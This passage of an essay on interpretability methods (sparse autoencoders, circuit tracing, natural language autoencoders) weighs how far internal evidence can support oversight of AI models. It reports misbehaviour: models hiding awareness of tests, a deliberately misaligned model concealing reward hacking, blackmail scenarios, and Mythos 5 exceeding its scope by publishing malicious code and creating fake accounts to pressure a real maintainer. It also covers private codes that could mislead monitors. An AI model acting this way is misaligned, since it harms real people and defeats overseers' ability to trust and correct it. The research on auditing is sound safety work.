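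The autoencoder finds these patterns without labels, so a person or another model has to name each one by studying the texts that activate it most. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features in Claude Mythos Preview related to concealment and strategic manipulation that were active while the model broke rules. The dictionaries can contain millions of features, but they have gaps that nobody can predict. Barez and colleagues add that many of the features may play no causal role.

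### Circuit tracing and interventions

Circuit tracing links features into a chain of causes. A program estimates how much each feature contributed to one word of the output, then draws the strongest influences as a graph. This method produced the account of how Claude adds 36 and 59.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to study a case that looked like dishonesty. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool and report the result. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the one it had computed itself. This explains where the 491 came from, though it doesn't excuse the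 model's silence about the tool's result.

Most graphs of this kind cover a single fragment of output, so a written loan assessment of 300 fragments would need 300 graphs. Barez and colleagues warn that a graph may capture only some of the computation behind even one fragment, and that nobody has a good way to summarise behaviour over a long answer.

Researchers can use probes, features and graphs to form hypotheses about causes. To test a hypothesis, they change the model's activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can delete a component's contribution, replace it with activations from another input, or steer the model by adding a chosen pattern. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if interventions like these support its causal claims.

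A bank whose probe had found postcodes in a model's activations could delete the pattern the probe uses and rerun 1,000 applications. If 60 decisions changed, the model was probably using the postcode. No change would be somewhat reassuring, but the model might hold the same information in a second form that the probe missed. Other parts of a network can also compensate for a deleted one, which researchers call the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behaviour by intervening is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism that normally produces it.

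### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary sentences. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a text *z* about it, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to make the squared error as small as possible:

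error = average of ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

where *AR*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from the text. If the text leaves out something important about *h*, the reconstructor can't restore it and the error stays high.

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − error / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation, *h̄*, every time. If that guess has an error of 10 and the NLA has an error of 3, the FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A score of 1 would be perfect reconstruction, and the NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE measures how accurately the activation is reconstructed from the text, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true. A harmful process could also be in the 20 to 40% of the variance that the text loses.

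Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce the difference between its output and the true activation. The verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation, and training reinforces those that led to better reconstructions. This score doesn't reward a text for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on a simpler task. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4 and gave the verbaliser's texts a readable style, which mostly survived later training.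 The verbaliser thus began by imitating another model's predictions about a language model's internal processing.

The pair could also have developed a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information. To check, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased the text or translated it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

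An NLA only partly meets the demand for evidence not written by the model under investigation, because its verbaliser is a retrained copy of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box. It could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, whereas a probe, which computes a weighted sum, has much less capacity to do so. The verbaliser differs from a model's explanation of itself in its training. A written rationale only has to resemble text that people would write or approve of, but a verbaliser scores well only if another network can rebuild the activation from its words. The researchers therefore think it may report honestly even where the original model would not.

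### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

One experiment used a poem to test whether the NLA's texts describe something that affects the model's output. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit several times.

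They then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited text into activations, and the researchers took the difference, Δ. They added this to the model's real activation at the line break:

new *h* = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the length of the push relative to the length of the activation. Suppose the real activation is (6, 8), which has length 10. The activation reconstructed from the original text is (5, 8), and the one reconstructed from the edited text is (8, 4), so Δ is (3, −4), with length 5. At α = 0.5, the push has length 5 and the new activation is (9, 4). The reconstruction from the original text was slightly off, but subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any error they share.

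When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The plan may be spread over several positions in the text, or it may matter most at a different layer from the one the NLA reads.

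The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the successes may also have come from the push making that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but put a note in its instructions offering a reward for even ones. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the NLA's texts. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random push of the same kind. The edit contained no numbers, so it must have worked through something like the model's representation of what earns a reward. However, the behaviour itself depends on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

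### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one safety test, the model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and found compromising information about him. In some runs, it declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

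Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports the same unspoken suspicion elsewhere. In an evaluation for destructive actions while coding, NLA texts indicated awareness of a test in 16% of runs, although the model never mentioned one. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

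Nobody can directly check what a model represents about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's readings changed as expected. The readings showed more signs of test awareness in evaluations than in real use. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the readings, and steering it away lowered them. When the researchers rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, the readings fell or stayed about the same. These checks agree, which is good evidence that the NLA detects something related to test awareness.

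The percentages themselves are less informative, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare one evaluation with another. The researchers read the activations at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response if any reading mentioned a test. If stray readings did so once in 1,000 positions, this rule would flag about 5% of responses by accident. The rule can also miss real cases, because 50 positions are a small sample of a long response. For this reason, the model wrote openly about being in a test more often than the NLA detected it in the blackmail test.

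The most convincing success concerns a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA texts referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers found the same early signs in conversations that switched to four other languages. The NLA texts led them to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, but the proof came from searching the data and finding such examples.

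A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score AI answers during training, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the common motive behind its strange habits. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, and auditors with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, in under 3%.

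That is a clear improvement, but about six audits in seven still failed. If attempts were independent, a developer who ran ten audits at a 13% success rate would have a 75% chance of getting at least one correct report, but would still have to work out which one it was. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA that read a later layer found individual habits but not the motive. The NLA was most useful when the auditor couldn't search the invented documents directly. With that access, the auditor often found the answer almost at once, and the NLA didn't help.

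### False details and mostly true themes

NLA texts often contain false statements. One text for the carrot couplet included the false claim that the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation, and they studied it by checking the texts' claims about the input. An NLA text for a passage on Korean historical records, for example, included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

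Statements about the general subject were usually true, and were true more often than statements that named people or gave quotations. Most false statements were at least somewhat related to the passage. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA texts for repeated themes and give little weight to any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

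These rules come from claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor needs to apply them to claims about what the model is representing, such as a plan to deceive, and has nothing to check those claims against. Fok and Weld's distinction between answers that people can verify and answers they can't also applies to interpretability tools. The same rules plausibly apply to claims about what the model is representing, but the experiment doesn't test this.

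In the case of the rigged tool, the NLA texts mentioned deception, which could have suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to mislead the user. But they mentioned it only where the model wrote 491, not before. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to hide it, and they used circuit tracing to confirm that it had worked out 491 in advance.

NLAs are practical only for selected passages because they generate so much text. The verbaliser produces about 500 fragments of text for each activation, so covering every position in a 400-fragment loan letter would produce 200,000 fragments, which nobody would read for a single application. A probe is much more realistic to run on every case because it needs only one weighted sum.

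### Internal readings in incident investigations

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on simulated computer networks, with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

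The model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. The attack was a terrible mistake about the facts if the model also represented them that way internally; otherwise, the model had written an excuse. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Internal evidence is meant to answer questions like this.

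Anthropic's September assessment shows how much such evidence could establish in a similar incident. Mythos 5 had been told that an exercise had no internet access, but a faulty set-up left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning trace, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation.

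Anthropic examined 234 actions where the trace described the environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA text contained a sign that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that typically come before a given word. It found patterns for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Both results suggest doubts that did not appear in what the model wrote.

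The published examples are thin evidence, though. One refers to a "real Stripe Checkout page", and "real" could just mean that the payment page worked. Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless. For 103 of them (4%), the NLA texts repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the argument it wrote. Anthropic says the internal results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state. It places more trust in reasoning traces and follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

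In behavioural experiments, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action out of context, and the copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had made that judgement in its trace for about 1% of actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of traces in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

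*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in the AISI case. The researchers edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still continued the attack in every replay with 16 edits, and in 3 of 25 replays even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

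These experiments expose a weak point in the argument for looking inside a model. The argument is based on the need for evidence that isn't simply written by the model. Activations provide such evidence, but so does comparing what the model does under slightly different conditions, because researchers choose the conditions and no single answer reveals the pattern. This comparison doesn't require a theory of what the activations mean. It can show that a stated belief doesn't control the behaviour, but not what does.

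Behavioural comparisons also become less reliable when a model recognises the replay as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis of the incident for this reason. The same problem makes it harder to tell whether newer Claude models have improved. They attack much less often in these replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic partly attributes this to better alignment training, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation.

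Steering a newer model's activations could help show whether its improvement came from better training or from test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already used steering to reduce signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6. If researchers did the same to the newer model during a replay and the attacks returned, test awareness would explain much of the improvement. If the attacks did not return, better training would be a more likely explanation, provided that the steering had removed the awareness and not just the signs of it.

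## How reliable the internal evidence is

An experiment that steers a model away from test awareness is informative only if researchers remove the pattern they think they are removing. This depends on premise M1, that the methods show what the model computes. Premise M2 is that the methods cover enough of the computation to reveal a harmful process. Researchers have tested both premises since 2025, partly on the same tools that Anthropic used in its audits.

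### One small network, thousands of explanations

If a network runs a particular algorithm, good methods should find that algorithm and reject the others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to try a huge number of candidate explanations one by one.

Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned a function called XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A bank would be using XOR if it ordered a manual review whenever exactly one of two credit agencies reported a default, because the agencies' records then conflict. The bank could compute this in at least two ways:

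- Check whether at least one agency reports a default and whether both do, and order a review if at least one does but not both.
- Check whether only agency A reports a default and whether only agency B does, and order a review in either case.

The two algorithms give the same answer for every applicant. But if an inspector asked whether the model ever checks if both agencies report a default, the answer would be yes for one algorithm and no for the other.

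Some researchers start with the network and look for a circuit that still gives the right answers when they remove everything else. They then interpret each neuron in it. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when neither agency reports a default, 0.5 when one does and 0.9 when both do. The neuron means "at least one" if the researcher counts anything above 0.3 as "on", but "both" if the cutoff is 0.7. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

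Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for it. They copy activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and their steps could be matched to the neurons in 159 ways in total. Barez and colleagues require interventions like these before they count an analysis as mechanistic, so two incompatible explanations can both meet that standard.

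The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these counts imply. With only six neurons between input and output, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and many interpretations probably differ in one small step. But as the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

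### Whether a useful explanation is enough

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It is good enough if it predicts the model's behavior and lets engineers change it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions, and they generally don't worry about which is true.

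For many practical purposes, an intervention on a model seems useful even if the circuit involved is uncertain. If deleting a pattern of activations stops a loan model from using postcodes, and tests on new applications confirm this, the bank doesn't need to determine which of several circuits the pattern belonged to.

Alignment researchers want to look inside models because tests of their outputs can't distinguish two models that compute the same answers differently. If two incompatible explanations fit every test researchers have run on a model's internals, those tests can't show which explanation is right either. Researchers can still look for an intervention on which the two explanations disagree, but they first have to know that the second explanation exists, and they usually stop at the first one that works.

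Choosing the simplest explanation isn't a reliable way to find the right one either, because in these experiments several were often equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every activation, including those it would otherwise leave out. Such a standard would bring M1 close to M2 and be far harder to meet in a large model.

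### What happens in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but several research teams have looked for competing ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that competing circuits still appear in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters (weights). *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain small groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If that holds for loan models, explanations will be least settled for borderline applicants, who are the most likely to ask for them.

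A circuit found in one model may also fail to carry over to another that behaves the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared six small language models on a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence received something. All six were at least about 99% accurate. The older model GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while the other five needed two. At a different test threshold, even models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training needed different numbers of heads. A bank that retrains its model therefore can't assume that last year's report on the internals still applies, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

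One circuit may not cover a whole task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that the circuit for one variant of a task explained another variant of the same task in fewer than half of 136 pairs. A specialist who has traced how a model handles salaried applicants may have learned little about how it handles the self-employed.

The reliability of internal evidence also depends on its level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task, but overlap so much between tasks that they reveal little about any particular one. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

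Finally, the result can depend on the analyst. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that circuits filed as evidence, rather than published as research, don't hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. Measurements of what the competing circuits did showed that they were not interchangeable, so they weren't just different drawings of the same mechanism. This is more serious for an auditor than the XOR counts, because two competent specialists could examine the same loan model and sign different reports.

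### Natural language autoencoders with odd starting points

Researchers can at least test circuits independently, by intervening and watching the output. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are instead trained to describe an activation in text that lets a second network rebuild it. They start by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, so their descriptions might reflect Claude more than the activation.

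In 2026, independent researchers tested this suspicion by changing the guesses. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one version, they added the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, and the NLA learned to end each text with it. But once the researchers began training the NLA to rebuild activations, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds, about an eighth of the way through that training.

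They then had Claude weave a love of Carthage into its guesses, for example by comparing the structure of a list to the city's merchant networks. These metaphors were harder to remove because they were mixed with useful content, but only 9% of the texts mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. A writer's irrelevant habits take up space in a text of limited length, so training replaces them with words that help rebuild the activation.

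The third version went worse. The researchers told Claude to write false statements related to the passage, and trained an NLA from those.

| Starting guesses | Variance explained after training | Claims true of the passage, before | Claims true of the passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one of them produced hardly any true claims. In the normal NLA, training to rebuild activations made the claims less accurate.

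A few correct words probably account for most of this result. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which covered that word, reached 0.67. The false statements may also have been false in consistent ways, which would let the second network learn to decode them.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the researchers used a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 are true much more often, with 64% of those about general themes correct. But that NLA explains less of the variance (0.61) than either of the Qwen NLAs, so a high reconstruction score is not evidence that an NLA's sentences are true.

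### Whether a fluent readout can mislead an expert

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from what the training rewards. They imagine an NLA text stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words is enough to find the right activation, so the part about the decision, which is what an auditor cares about, could be missing or wrong without much effect on the score. Training would even reward a false account of the decision if it moved the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

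Šekrst and Geld apply the same argument to Anthropic's checks on its readings of test awareness. They accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that represented only "this prompt looks artificial" would have passed the same checks, so the checks don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating NLA texts as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld think this advice works best in the cases where it is least needed. Researchers could confirm the suspicion about mismatched training data by searching the data, but for a hidden goal in a real model, there may be nothing to search. Šekrst and Geld compare this to experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice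 and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The experimenters could tell the reasons were wrong because they had recorded the original choice, but an auditor usually has no such record of what a model was doing.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how much a reader could get from an NLA's descriptions in a favourable case. The reader was the NLA's own second network rather than a person, and it could compare its reconstruction with the real activation. It picked the right description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made altered descriptions by changing a single claim to something absent from the conversation. The network preferred the original to the altered version only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

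With 35 comparisons, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the second result could reflect either guessing or a modest ability. Denamganaï tested only one NLA, and only its claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it. But a human auditor, unlike this reader, can't compare a description with the activation.

Denamganaï also reworded the descriptions. This made little difference, so this NLA had not developed a private code, but others may. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) replaced the second network with an independently trained one and found wording that only the original network could use, so a private code can also make reconstruction scores misleading.

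An expert can probably be misled much as the loan officer can, because a fluent sentence about a motive is easy to believe and nothing in it shows whether it is true. Unlike a loan officer with a written rationale, the expert has some protection, because she knows that single claims are unreliable and can run an intervention. But it would be better to measure this than to assume it, for example by giving auditors a mixture of genuine and altered NLA texts and computing their discernment, as Bansal and colleagues effectively did for ordinary users.

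### What the texts do add

NLAs still have some value, and the best evidence for it comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked the small open model Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. This supports M1, because the activations evidently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked but the NLA could extract.

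The results were worse for questions about causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. Another model then tried to determine this from the NLA text alone. Its performance stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much.

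Their tentative explanation is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite work by Karvonen and co-authors in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the plain transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A bank that wants to know whether a manager's remark decided an application would therefore do better to rerun the application without the remark.

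Longer training didn't reliably help either. Scores for the period of a book and for methods of solving mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing had more success with a short final phase in which a second model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLA learned to be vague. The second model could check only claims about the text, so an NLA might become more accurate about names and dates but not about motives.

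### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a dictionary of features, also had a gap between how well they scored and how useful they were. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda described how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had spent most of 2024 on them. For the first half of that year, the team mainly tried to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features. Nanda doesn't think the team learned much from this, because nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible.

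The team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks and reported largely negative results in 2025. A classifier built from readable features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, although the team had expected it to. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget particular knowledge.

Nanda concludes from these experiments that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of when a model behaves oddly, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. A bank worried about postcodes would do better to train a probe on postcodes. If its model rejects a group of sound applicants and nobody can see why, a sparse autoencoder might be worth the effort.

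These results bear on usefulness more than on M1. An autoencoder could describe a model quite faithfully and still perform worse than a probe, because it has to describe everything while the probe has to find only one thing. But the results did remove one reason to believe that the autoencoder's features are the units in which the model computes, since we would expect such units to help more on new data than these features did.

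On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. Under their new approach, which they call pragmatic interpretability, they choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. Near-complete understanding of a model still seemed far out of reach to them, and the successes they could cite had come from partial understanding. Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly.

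Their favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had appeared to behave perfectly in alignment tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the activations for prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Nanda stresses how crude the method was. Šekrst and Geld's objection also applies to the method, since the pattern might represent artificial-looking prompts instead of a belief about being tested. Either way, Anthropic learned that its perfect score was wrong. Prediction and control were enough to show this, but they wouldn't have been enough to show that the model was safe.

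*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the change, arguing that when researchers compare every method with easy-to-run tests of behaviour, only work that does well in the comparison survives, and understanding is neglected. That is a fair worry about a young field, where a method may need years before it outperforms anything. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, M2 will not hold for the most capable models, however long researchers keep trying.

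### Why a clean report is weak evidence

M2 matters most when an inspection finds nothing. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that its loan model uses a proxy for ethnicity, and hires a specialist whose methods would catch half of all such proxies. If she finds one, the bank knows that the model uses a proxy. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%, because she would also find nothing in half of the models that do use one. Her methods would have to catch more than 90% of proxies for that result to bring the chance below 1%.

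Nobody knows that percentage for a real language model. It isn't the same as the share of the computation that a tool covers, because the uncovered part may not resemble the rest. Researchers tend to explain simple mechanisms first, and a harmful process could well be complicated or spread thinly over many components.

The usual NLA reads one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and can miss information that is easier to read elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing tested versions of Qwen3-8B that researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of these words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained to read. The secret also showed up far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. An auditor who looked only at the usual layer, or sampled only later positions, could have missed it.

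Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA reads 28 layers together, which helped with both the early-layer secrets and patterns planted in an early layer. They also tried averaging activations over a stretch of text to cover long documents with less computation. This made invented facts easier to spot, because signs of invention were present throughout the passage, but it obscured the secret word. No single setting was best for both, so an auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for can't choose the right one in advance.

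Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of models may fail unexpectedly. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

### Anthropic's new priorities and the case for neurons

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had pursued a full account of neural networks for longer than most, has also changed direction. In the team's update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that it had aimed to break models down into readable components and describe how they interact. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

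Lindsey's reasons differ from DeepMind's and emphasize need. Reading models' outputs and reasoning traces may catch fewer problems in future, and incidents such as attacks on real computer systems need investigating now. These reasons support using imperfect internal evidence, but they don't show that the evidence is good.

Anthropic already uses internal monitors in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to serve as the main defence. This approach is sensible, given that the evidence partly supports M1 and barely supports M2. A monitor that catches some problems the other safeguards miss is worth having, as long as nobody takes the absence of an alert to mean there is no problem. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and notes that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

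The older ambition also gained support in late 2026, when Nick Cammarata and a group at Anthropic separately reported that individual neurons are more readable than most researchers had thought. A main reason researchers built sparse autoencoders was that they believed neurons mix unrelated concepts. If many neurons can be read directly, researchers depend less on a second network that may describe the first one wrongly, and they have a fixed list of parts to work through, which would help with M2.

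It would help less with M1. Méloux and colleagues could inspect all six neurons between the inputs and output of their XOR network, yet they found tens of thousands of accounts of what those neurons did together.

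## Whose trust internal evidence can support

Even if specialists agreed on what a network computes, most of its users couldn't follow the evidence. Premise M3 is that a finding about a model's internals holds when the tool is in use, and that people who rely on the tool may rely on the finding. A loan officer can't read activations, so a designer would have to explain them to her, or she would have to rely on an expert who has studied them. She might also do without internal evidence if the tool has a good enough track record.

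### Showing users a chart of the activations

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a way to translate a model's activations into a chart for users. They asked 80 online participants to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any conversation. Before chatting, 42 participants saw a chart of the chatbot's predicted personality, computed from activations. The other 38 saw only definitions of the personality traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with the bot and revise the prompt.

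To measure empathy, for example, Karny and colleagues had a language model write pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model behind the chatbots, answered the same questions under both. The average activations for compassionate answers minus those for detached answers give a direction, *b*. If a participant's prompt produces activations *a* at its last fragment, its score is

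score = (*a*·*b*) / ‖*b*‖

With two activations and a direction of (3, 4), a prompt that produces (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and one that produces (−2, −1) scores −2, which counts as unempathetic. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 was the highest score they could get from prompts written to be as extreme as possible.

They checked the scores on prompts written to express each trait at five levels. The level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 34% for hallucination (stating falsehoods). So the chart was least reliable for two of the three traits related to safety. The check compared the scores with what the prompts asked for, not with how the chatbots behaved.

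| Average per participant | With chart | Without chart | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the chat (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | .042 |
| "Did you arrive at your desired character?" (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | .315 |
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | .452 |

Participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. Those who saw it also trusted their chatbots more after the chat, a small-to-medium difference (*d* = 0.46, or just under half a standard deviation). But the chart didn't lead them to revise their prompts more, produce chatbots with different traits or feel closer to the character they wanted. It also didn't make them more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

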